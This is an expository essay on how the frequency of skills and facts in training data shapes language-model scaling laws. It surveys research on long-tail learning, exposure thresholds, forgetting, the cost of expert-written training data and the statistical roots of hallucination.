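Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studies the simplest possible learner, which memorises the right answer for every item it meets and fails on every other item, so τ is 1. Its error after n examples is the chance that the next item is new, which is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ over all items. If there are m equally common items, the error is about e^(−n/m), which falls exponentially. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the error falls along the slow curve derived above. The learner is the same in both cases, so the slowness comes entirely from the data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for learning in general, with exponential curves in uniform environments and power laws in environments with a heavy tail of rare situations.

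Hutter also applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the different words occur only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because the file contains a finite number of words and the learner eventually meets them all. The slow curve lasts only as long as there are rarer items left to find. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, since his learner never generalises from one item to another, but he still believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

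Michaud, Liu and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that knowledge comes in pieces that a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most useful pieces first. A piece might be a single fact or a procedure such as addition. They require τ exposures to learn a piece, where Hutter required one, and add a limit on the network's size. If each piece occupies a fixed number of parameters, the number of pieces a network can hold is proportional to its size N, and the remaining loss falls as N^(−α). The exponents in the scaling law are then linked by β = α/(1 + α).

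To test this, Michaud and colleagues built a problem out of 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each input was a string of bits, part of which indicated the task. The answer depended on whether the number of ones in three of 100 positions was odd or even. Each task used a different set of three positions, which the network had to discover. The loss on any one task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for common tasks than for rare ones. The average loss over all 500 tasks fell along a smooth power law. This shows that many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve, but not that text works this way, because the experimenters chose the frequencies and made the tasks independent.

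Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, work out the mathematics of learning for the same kind of problem. In their model, the strength of skill k after training time T, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

strength = 1 / (1 + A × e^(−r × p_k × T))

where A depends on the starting point and r on the learning rate and the size of the target. The curve is S-shaped, with a slow start, a quick rise and a plateau. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill ten times rarer goes through exactly the same curve ten times more slowly.

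The basic version of this model has the skills built in and can learn one from a single example, while a real network has to discover the relevant positions. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by calibrating the model on the first skill alone. The model then gave good predictions of when a small network would acquire four rarer skills as they varied the training time, the amount of data or the size of the network. The calibration also worked for training time in a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. Predicting the rarer skills is a stricter test than fitting a curve afterwards, though all five skills were equally difficult by design.

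Their solution also gives the computing power required, which they define as network size multiplied by training time. The most efficient use of computing power is to make the network just large enough for the skills it has time to learn. Reaching ten times further down the list then takes a network ten times larger and, with α = 1, training 100 times longer, so the computing power has to rise a thousandfold.

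In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive the same curves without assuming a particular kind of network. They assume that patterns contribute to the loss independently, that the learner masters common patterns before rare ones, and that examples are drawn at random from a fixed source. They also prove that the number of exposures a pattern needs doesn't affect the exponent. If every pattern takes 1,000 exposures instead of one, the learner needs about 1,000 times as much data to get equally far, but the slope of the scaling curve stays the same. Researchers therefore can't infer the number of exposures from the slope, even though they need that number to forecast when the learner will master a particular pattern.

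Zou and colleagues point out that removing part of the tail from a dataset would make the loss fall faster. Their formula also implies that a learner acquires fewer patterns from the same amount of data when the tail is lighter, so the faster fall is misleading for someone who wants rare skills. The loss improves because fewer examples require rare patterns, so missing those patterns adds less to it.

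### How well language models fit

Evidence from real text is thinner. Michaud and colleagues examined seven Pythia language models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, with sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Across the six smallest models, loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model didn't fit the trend, and they left it out of the estimate.

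Michaud and colleagues also tracked how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single skill, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills at once, but concede that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation.

A small experiment by nostalgebraist supports the explanation that improvement is smooth. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters name George Washington as every president, while models with 3 billion give the correct order. He gave GPT-2 models a list of the presidents with their dates and looked at how they ranked the possible names at each point. The smaller models gave the right name a low probability, but it was often among their ten best guesses. They had partial knowledge, which a test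 of only their top answer would have missed.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to find the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by how similarly training on each would adjust the model's parameters. Many of the groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

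That result fits the theory, but it would also fit quite different ones. With an exponent between 1.04 and 1.44, skills ten times further down the ranking need 11 to 28 times as much data. A sample of 10,000 tokens that a very small model already predicts well also can't contain much evidence about skills that come up once in a billion tokens. Nobody has measured whether the power law continues that far, so applying the theory to the rarest skills is an extrapolation.

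Michaud and colleagues conclude from their model that researchers could forecast when language models will acquire an ability if they could estimate how often it would help to predict the training text. Such an estimate would be a better basis for a forecast than the average loss. Making it requires recognising when the ability would help, which is easy for addition and much harder for something like good judgement.

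### Games in which common positions are not the important ones

Frequency can be a poor guide to importance. Board games are useful for studying this because researchers can count how often each position occurs. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted positions for AlphaZero, a method that trains a neural network to play a game by having it play against itself. AlphaZero uses reinforcement learning rather than text prediction, but the same questions about frequency arise.

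In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of positions follow Zipf's law. All games start from the same position and then branch, so the first few positions recur constantly and most later ones are rare. Even random play produces roughly this pattern. Neumann and Gros found that the networks judged common positions most accurately and did steadily worse on rarer ones, even though the common positions are harder. An exact solver needs far longer to evaluate them because so much of the game remains to be played. Frequency therefore mattered more than difficulty. Accuracy declined gradually rather than at the sharp boundary predicted by the model of separate skills, probably because positions in a game are not independent skills.

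In Oware and Checkers, by contrast, players remove pieces as they go, so many different games finish with the same few nearly empty boards. In Oware, the hundred or so most common positions are openings, but more than 80% of the positions ranked after them are endings. As networks for these two games got larger, they played better up to a point, then worse. In Oware, where this pattern was clearest, the larger networks evaluated endings more accurately but openings less accurately.

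The largest Oware network learned about openings early in its training, then lost some of that knowledge as it got better at endings. This was a bad trade because openings strongly influence who wins, whereas endings are so simple that AlphaZero's search through possible moves can usually solve them without the network's help. The network's average loss kept improving while its loss on openings got worse, so anyone watching only the average would have missed the problem.

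The simple frequency model explains why the larger networks went on to learn the endings, but not why they forgot the openings, some of which were more common still. Neumann and Gros suspect this happens because, in self-play, the value of an opening changes as the players improve, while the result of a nearly finished game hardly changes, so knowledge of endings is more stable. Text doesn't change in this way during pretraining, so the forgetting may not carry over to language models. Neumann and Gros also could not fix the problem by removing late positions from the training data. Their results are good evidence that frequency influences what a network learns best, and a warning that large numbers of common but trivial cases may do harm.

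### Proportional and exponential costs

How much data a rare skill needs depends on why it is rare. A single independent skill needs k/p tokens, where k is the number of exposures required to learn it and p is its frequency per token, so the requirement grows only in proportion to the skill's rarity. If a skill takes 1,000 exposures to learn and comes up once in a billion tokens, it needs 10¹² tokens, which is only a thirtieth of a training set of 3 × 10¹³.

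The data needed to learn a skill grows exponentially with the number of uncommon conditions that must coincide before the skill is called for. For example, a doctor might ask, in a language with few speakers, about a rare disease in a patient who takes an unusual drug. If each of m conditions independently holds with probability q, all of them hold with probability qᵐ. The table assumes that each condition holds once in 1,000 tokens and that the combination takes 1,000 exposures to learn.

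| Conditions that must coincide | Frequency of the combination | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10³ | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 3 | 1 in 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| 4 | 1 in 10¹² | 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

A large training set can easily cover three conditions. Covering four would take more than the estimated stock of high-quality human text, and five would take 2,500 times that stock. Each extra condition multiplies the amount of text needed by 1,000, so finding a little more text makes almost no difference.

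Such combinations can still matter because there are so many. If each condition is one of 1,000 equally likely alternatives, there are a trillion combinations of four. Each combination is extremely rare, but every case is an instance of one of them. A model that could handle only the combinations it was trained on would keep receiving new ones.

The model may need far fewer tokens than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, conditions in real text are rarely independent. If the fourth condition holds in one case out of ten whenever the other three do, the combination has a frequency of 1 in 10¹⁰ and needs only 10¹³ tokens. Second, a model might learn to handle each condition separately and then combine them. It would get 1,000 exposures to each condition from about a million tokens and might need little or no practice with the combination. The number of tokens needed grows exponentially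 with the number of conditions only when the model has to learn the combination as a new skill.

### Assumptions that opponents dispute

The main dispute is over whether skills are learned independently. In all these theoretical models, practice at one skill doesn't help with any other, so learning each rare skill requires enough examples of that skill. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that skills may instead form a hierarchy in which some depend on others. Such dependence can change the shape of the learning curve. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), for example, learning the rules of an artificial layered grammar gives an S-shaped curve instead of Hutter's power law. If rare skills consist largely of common ones, a model will learn them sooner than their own frequency would suggest. Dependence can also slow learning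 if tasks compete for space inside a model or a skill has prerequisites that are rare themselves.

The models also draw examples at random from a source with fixed frequencies, so more data means more from the same source. Developers, however, can choose a different source. Neumann and Gros cite a chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues that changed only how often positions appeared in training. The network solved puzzles better when positions were sampled evenly than when they were sampled as often as people play them.

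Finally, the simple derivation gives every skill the same threshold τ. Hsu and Chater's estimates for "donate" and "that" suggest this is wrong, and a learner may master a rare skill before a more common one if each example of it is informative enough. The threshold also depends on the learner. Michaud and colleagues note that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, whereas in their theory extra parameters only provide capacity for more skills. If a better model needed 10 exposures where an earlier one needed 1,000, a skill that comes up once in 10¹² tokens would take 10¹³ tokens to learn instead of 10¹⁵, and a training set of 3 × 10¹³ tokens would be large enough.

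## The case that rare material can be supplied on purpose

Whoever assembles the training data partly controls how often a skill appears in it. A developer who wants a model to do advanced mathematics can remove web pages that contain none and pay mathematicians to write more. In *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), Beren Millidge, a researcher with experience of training language models, argues that developers can make a rare skill more common in the data because "we can control the data distribution". He still agrees that models learn common patterns before rare ones, and that the frequencies in natural data explain the shape of scaling laws.

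### What a model learns first

In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), Millidge describes the same order of learning as Michaud and colleagues, in which models first learn the features that lower the loss most. He expects a model trained on raw web text to learn forum styles, celebrity gossip and news long before any serious mathematics or AI research. The text does contain mathematics, but the model has to learn a great deal of other material first.

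Millidge doesn't think this order reflects difficulty. Good models often have a lower loss on hard mathematical text than on an ordinary blog, because the steps of a proof follow from earlier text, while a blogger chooses odd words, changes the subject and mentions unfamiliar people. If he is right, a developer can train a model on the hard material directly, without training it on blogs first. He presents this as a practitioner's impression.

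His worked example, which he calls schematic, puts advanced mathematics at about rank 10⁶ in raw web text. If filtering and newly made examples raise it to rank 10⁵ or 10⁴, he estimates that a developer needs 10 to 100 times fewer resources to reach the same ability. The model of independent skills gives a larger reduction. For each tenfold rise in the ranking, the network can be ten times smaller and, with the exponent from real language models, needs 12 times less data, for a combined reduction of about 120 times. But nobody has measured the rank of advanced mathematics in either kind of data, so both figures only illustrate how the argument works.

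### The arithmetic of a mixture

A skill that comes up once in 10⁹ tokens and takes 1,000 exposures to learn needs 10¹² tokens of training. If a developer adds material until the skill comes up once in 10⁴ tokens, a model needs only 10⁷ tokens, which is 100,000 times fewer. The added material leaves less room for other data. It takes up 0.01% of the training data if each exposure is a single token, and 5% if each exposure needs a 500-token example to give it context.

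Shares of the data must add up to one, so at most 10,000 skills can each have a ten-thousandth of it. But giving skills equal shares still greatly reduces the data needed to learn the rare ones. In the earlier example with α = 1 and 100 exposures per skill, a learner needed about 160 trillion examples to reach the millionth skill. If a developer presented those million skills equally often, 100 million examples would be enough for all of them.

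A large training run usually has room for examples of rare skills. With a thousand 500-token examples per skill, a tenth of a training set of 3 × 10¹³ tokens can hold examples of six million skills. The difficulty is that people or programs would have to produce six billion correct examples.

Dwarkesh Patel set out an early version of this dispute in *Will scaling work?*, a 2023 debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The sceptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more text than seems to exist. The believer replies that models look inefficient because most of their training data is irrelevant junk, and that developers will learn to make better material. The mixture arithmetic supports the believer for any skill that someone can write examples of, but not for a skill that no one can demonstrate or check.

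### How much recent progress is progress in data

Forecasters often divide progress in AI into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", by which they mean whatever computing power doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concedes that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, since it includes better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that data accounts for a large part of this progress. His main example is Qwen3, which has practically the same design and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3's developers trained it on more data, and on far more mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He suspects that Llama 2 still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on that knowledge.

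Millidge offered no detailed evidence but proposed that someone train old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study published on Patel's site, reports a small experiment of this kind. The researchers combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Using the newest data cut the computing power needed to reach the same scores by a factor of 12, and using the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

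That favours Millidge, but the models were tiny. The researchers warn that larger ones may gain less from careful filtering, and that the main benefit of newer designs may have been to make very large training runs possible. The 12-fold figure also depends on the test. A collection that included scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did much worse than one of web pages linked from Reddit, probably because the test questions resemble ordinary web prose. As Millidge's argument implies, one collection can be better than another only for a particular purpose.

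A reader commenting on a repost of Beren's 2025 essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* cited a study that instead attributes nearly all the estimated gains to changes in design and scale. The reader noted, however, that the study measures loss on a fixed body of text, so it wouldn't capture the benefit of choosing different text.

### Buying expertise one skill at a time

*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, June 2026) describes how AI companies obtain rare material by paying firms such as Mercor and Surge to hire experts for very specific jobs. Advertisements seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research templates. Patel says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, draw up marking criteria and explain their reasoning. Their examples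 also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which has the model make many attempts and adjusts it towards those that score well, so it works only if the model sometimes succeeds.

Patel thinks this is a very inefficient way to learn, but that the inefficiency may not matter commercially. It would never be worth training a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become competent. It can be worth training a model this way, because the company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Much office work also consists of common tasks, which are the easiest to list.

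A rough calculation shows how far this argument applies. Suppose people bring a model a million kinds of task, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. Suppose also that each kind takes 1,000 examples, and that an expert paid $100 an hour needs an hour to write one. Covering one kind of task then costs $100,000. The last column divides that cost by the number of times the rarest covered task would come up in a billion sessions.

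| Kinds of task covered, most common first | Share of sessions covered | Total cost | Cost per use of the rarest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | $100 million | $1.40 |
| 10,000 | 68% | $1 billion | $14 |
| 100,000 | 84% | $10 billion | $140 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | $100 billion | $1,400 |

Covering the first thousand kinds is cheap and accounts for half the sessions. After that, each tenfold increase in spending raises that share by only 16 percentage points. Ten billion sessions would cut every figure in the last column to a tenth, so a company with more users can afford to cover more of the list. Real costs may be much higher. A skill that takes 300 experts a 40-hour week each would cost $1.2 million, twelve times the figure assumed here.

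Mercor already pays its more than 30,000 contractors over $1.5 million a day, at rates of up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which relays reporting by *Business Insider*. On the table's assumptions, that would cover about 15 new kinds of task a day, or 5,500 a year. The research firm Sacra estimates that customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year with Mercor by the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Both of Sacra's figures include the money Mercor goes on to pay its experts.

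*Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, expects demand for specialised knowledge to keep growing as models improve. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the frequency argument supports the same prediction. Once a company has covered the common tasks, the remaining tasks are rarer and need narrower expertise.

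### Work that nobody can list in advance

Millidge and Patel both accept that nobody can buy examples of a skill before noticing that it is missing. In his 2025 essay, Millidge compares buying expert data to building the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists helped write out their knowledge as explicit rules. He thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow. He came to expect human-level AI somewhat later because the need for so much handmade material suggests that the models still lack some essential ability to learn.

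Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel argues that this would take a separate training effort for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, while a person learns such tasks on the job. Only a few people will ever need a model for such a task, so the effort of training it can't be spread over billions of sessions.

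Patel also argues that a worker's tasks change from day to day, so no list of tasks prepared in advance would be enough to automate even one job. That is probably too strong for some jobs. In his June 2026 essay, he accepts that some are mechanical enough to automate, citing bank tellers and travel agents as examples from before modern AI. But he thinks that others, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote the essay.

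A skill may be easy to name but impossible to practise at scale. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel explains that reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. They can do this with a programming problem, but a real shop would block them from its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites, though this is expensive. No one can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times to find out which decision determined the result, and the result may take years to arrive.

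Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, adds that people have left few usable records of most kinds of work. Code is a direct record of a programmer's work, but most writing about negotiation or fundraising only describes the work or gives advice. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. He argues that better learning methods wouldn't help where there is no relevant data. His argument is weaker for tasks that resemble recorded ones, since a model may be able to apply what it learned from those. Reed's evidence that such transfer is limited is mostly anecdotal.

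### The bet on automated AI research

Patel reports that AI companies plan to handle the work they can't prepare for by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers invent a method that learns from far fewer examples. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he now expects AI research to be automated from end to end, though he calls this a "reluctant view". Even if he is right, the automated researchers might not find such a method.

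Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will discover how to give themselves that ability, when people have been trying for most of a century. He also reads the companies' spending as a sign that they doubt automated researchers will arrive soon. An automated researcher doesn't need to make a consultant's slides, so a company that expected one soon would have little reason to teach its models to make them. But a company could expect automated research in a few years and still want the income from slides until then, so the spending is weak evidence of doubt.

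The plan looks more promising for skills that people have already recorded. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites a remark by Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data came from changing the data, training a model and seeing how it scored, a kind of trial and error that automated researchers could do. They could therefore speed up the supply of useful material without any breakthrough in learning. Reed's objection still applies to work with no records and no reliable test. He doubts that researchers shut inside a data centre could tell whether a new learning method was better without real problems to try it on.

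One reader of the repost argued that companies may not need the breakthrough. They could find valuable skills that models lack, build training material for those skills, include it in the next large run and repeat. The reader thought this could automate most jobs within about a decade, even if models remained much less efficient than the brain. The reader also thought AI was already beginning to speed up the process. Nobody in the discussion could answer the reader's question about how much it would cost to give every major occupation the treatment that mathematics and programming are getting.

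Patel's preferred solution is for models to learn from the work people give them, so that users would supply unanticipated tasks as they came up. He imagines a model that works with someone for a week and, if the person approves, passes what it learned into the next version. But one person's week contains very little data by the standards of current training. His example of a released product that already learns from use is a tool that suggests edits to programmers, which learns a single task from more than 400 million requests a day.

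## How many examples a fact or a skill needs

The more examples of rare material a model needs, the longer it takes for enough of them to turn up by chance, and the more effort it takes to supply them deliberately. Researchers have measured how many examples are needed mainly for facts, which are easier than skills to count in text and to test.

### The order in which models learn

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design on the same 5.1 billion tokens of web text. Each copy started from different random settings and read the text in a different order. The researchers saved each copy 222 times during training and measured each saved version's loss on the same million tokens of unseen text.

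After 3.3 million tokens of training, 99.8% of the tokens the models wrote were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 33 million, they kept repeating phrases such as "of the first", and after 330 million they could usually finish a sentence sensibly. Their predictions went through corresponding stages, first resembling a table of how common each token is, then a table of which token tends to follow which, and then tables based on sequences of three, four and five tokens.

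The models learned frequent tokens earlier, predicted them better in the end and were less likely to forget them. But frequency accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how much the models forgot, and a token's predictability from the four tokens before it accounted for another 15%. Some tokens seemed to be learned early even though they were very unlikely to follow the four tokens before them. For nearly all of these, the loss reached its lowest point early but hardly improved on chance, which means the models never learned them.

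The loss on individual tokens often jumped up or down, and the five copies tended to jump at the same stage of training. Each copy was trained on the text in a different order, so the particular examples it had just seen can't explain the shared timing. Chang, Tu and Bergen conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others. If so, skills are not all independent, as the simple frequency models assume, though those models may still predict the general order in which skills are learned.

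The same stages appear in larger models and in models with different designs. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 saved versions of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The models were transformers or used one of two newer designs, Mamba and RWKV, that process text in sequence. Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how similar its meaning is to that of its context.

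That is strong evidence that the early course of learning depends more on the text than on the model's design. It is weaker evidence about rare knowledge, because Michaelov and colleagues built their test only from sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which excludes most names. The remaining 2% of the variation could also include much of what people care about, since rare abilities affect so few words.

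### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how often the facts behind trivia questions appeared in the training data. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten matching documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by an average of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

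When the researchers read a sample of 300 of these documents, only a third had enough information to answer the question, and another 27% had some relevant information. Ten thousand documents may therefore represent only three or four thousand real exposures. The count also doesn't show how many exposures any one fact needs, because it averages over questions of different kinds.

Two checks count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the deletion made little difference on questions with only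 a few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, and extending that line gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest model they tested. The paper also gives 10¹⁵ as an example of the required size, which suggests that the data only loosely constrain the estimate. The BLOOM models were all trained on the same text, so the line describes the effect of adding parameters without adding mentions of the facts.

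### How much a model can store

A model needs space to store a fact as well as exposures to it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this space by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. Because the researchers chose these details at random from lists of known length, they could calculate exactly how much information each biography contained. For example, a birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, so storing it took log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The whole biography came to about 48 bits, not counting the name.

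Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold roughly four million of these biographies after 1,000 exposures to each, and half as many after 100. These figures are for models filled to capacity, and a model with plenty of spare capacity might learn a single fact from fewer exposures.

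The same facts were much harder to learn when the training text also contained a lot of junk. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and reported how far storage fell below the 1 bit per parameter reached with 100 exposures and no junk. The table's last column converts their results into bits.

| Exposures to each useful fact | Bits per parameter without junk | Bits per parameter with junk |
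|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | – | 0.33 |
| 600 | – | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

At 100 exposures, the junk reduced the model's storage of useful facts by 95%. Much of this loss was avoidable. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify an encyclopedia, storage at 100 exposures rose from 0.05 to about 0.5 bits per parameter. The model learned to favor the marked passages from the text alone, without being told what the marker meant.

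### What a model forgets between exposures

The waiting-time arithmetic assumes that exposures add up, so that ten spread over a year of training teach a model as much as ten in a row. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested how well a model retains what it learns. They resumed training on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data was also public. They inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the normal text. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, once every 100 batches, either word for word or in paraphrase.

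Each time a model trained on a passage, it gave the facts in it a higher probability, which then fell as training continued on other text. This is interference, in which later updates on common examples undo what a model learned from a rare one. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, the share of the gain that survived fell by 14 to 26 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of batches since the model last trained on the passage, so it forgot quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

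If the decline continued at that rate, the gain would vanish after between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the stage of training and the kind of test. Chang, Park and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold", a gap between exposures to a fact beyond which the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next, so that no amount of further training will teach it the fact. Sixteen of their 18 estimates imply that a model would never learn a fact that appears once in 10¹² tokens.

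If the threshold exists, incidental data will not eventually teach a model everything, but the evidence for a threshold is thin. The researchers followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so even the shortest estimate extrapolates the trend more than tenfold. A small part of the gain might last indefinitely. The researchers caution that the true threshold may differ from these estimates and will vary from fact to fact, partly because related facts in the data may help.

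How quickly a model forgets also depends on how developers train it. With batches a sixteenth of the normal size, the estimated time to complete forgetting was dozens of times shorter. The model forgot repeated passages more slowly late in training, when developers make each update smaller. It gained more from exact repetitions than from paraphrases but also forgot them faster, so the gain that remained was about the same.

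### Shares of the data too small to learn from

A model can also fail to learn facts that appear often in its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 410 million parameters on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies of 1.28 million people, varying the biographies' share of the text. When biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the text, the model learned almost nothing about them. At 40%, it answered 80% of questions correctly.

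The researchers also tried training for longer. They trained a model with 70 million parameters on 512 billion tokens, a fifth of them from 320,000 biographies. Its accuracy was still close to zero, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times, three times as often as Allen-Zhu and Li had needed to fill their models. Forgetting of the kind seen in OLMo probably doesn't explain this, because each biography appeared about every 170 million tokens, hundreds of times more often than the shortest estimated threshold requires, although a model this much smaller than OLMo may forget faster.

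Gu and colleagues explain the result by the limited space in the model. Suppose that a model has room for M bits and uses them wherever they reduce its loss most. Its loss on web text follows a scaling law:

L = C + A/M^α

One more bit of space for web text then lowers the loss by about αA/M^(α+1). Using that bit for part of a fact that comes up with frequency f lowers the loss by about f, because the model saves one bit each time the fact appears. The fact is worth storing only if

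f > αA/M^(α+1)

Below that frequency, the model does better by using its capacity for web text than for the fact, however many times the fact has appeared in training. More training text with the same mixture does not help, because it leaves f unchanged. A larger model helps because it has already stored the more valuable patterns in web text, and the remaining ones are worth less.

The formula predicts that the threshold frequency falls with model size M as M^(−1.28). In a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was −1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Three families of publicly available models showed a similar trend on questions about real people and things, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. The slope differed between families.

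If the measured exponent held up to a trillion parameters, the threshold would be about 8,000 times lower than for the model with 410 million. A biography could then reach the threshold by appearing about ten times in 3 × 10¹³ tokens. This extrapolates a long way from small models, but it suggests that lack of space mainly limits small models, and that in the largest ones, too few exposures are more likely to limit learning before lack of space does.

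Gu and colleagues also found that they could teach a model more by showing it fewer facts. They discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies, so that each remaining one appeared twice as often. Accuracy over the full set rose from almost zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was again almost zero. A developer who adds a little rare material on each of many subjects could therefore get much less from it than one who adds more material on each of fewer subjects.

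### Estimating what the model has not seen

Models fail to learn many facts because the training data hardly mention them, not because the models forget them or run out of space. We can estimate how many are missing with a simple calculation. Suppose a text gives people's birthdays 100 times, with ten people mentioned eight times each and twenty people mentioned once each. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the person doesn't appear in the other 99, because twenty of the 100 mentions are of people who appear only once. The chance that the next birthday in the text belongs to someone new should be about the same.

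This is Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The estimate depends on the share of mentions, not the share of people. In the example, two thirds of the people appear once, but they make up only a fifth of the mentions.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the estimate to work out how often a calibrated model should state false facts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) applies the same comparison to a language model's statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in natural text belong to people absent from the model's training data, about a fifth of the birthdays a calibrated model writes will also be for such people. The model has to guess these birthdays,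 and almost all of its guesses will be wrong.

The result assumes that, among the statements the model hasn't seen, false ones greatly outnumber true ones and the true ones look no more plausible than the false ones. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, under these conditions, the model's rate of false statements is approximately the chance that the next fact is new. The approximation gets worse as the training text grows relative to the number of plausible unseen statements.

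Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general bound. They imagine using the model to sort statements into true and false, in a test where half are true and half are random falsehoods. If the model gives the wrong label to a share c of them, then

share of output that is false ≥ 2c − v/e − δ

where v is the number of valid statements, e is the number of false ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is normally small after pretraining. For birthdays that never appeared in training, the model can do no better than a coin toss, so c is one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so v/e is 1/364. The bound then says that at least 99.7% of such birthdays will be wrong, less δ. For a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar people, they expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear exactly once in the training data.

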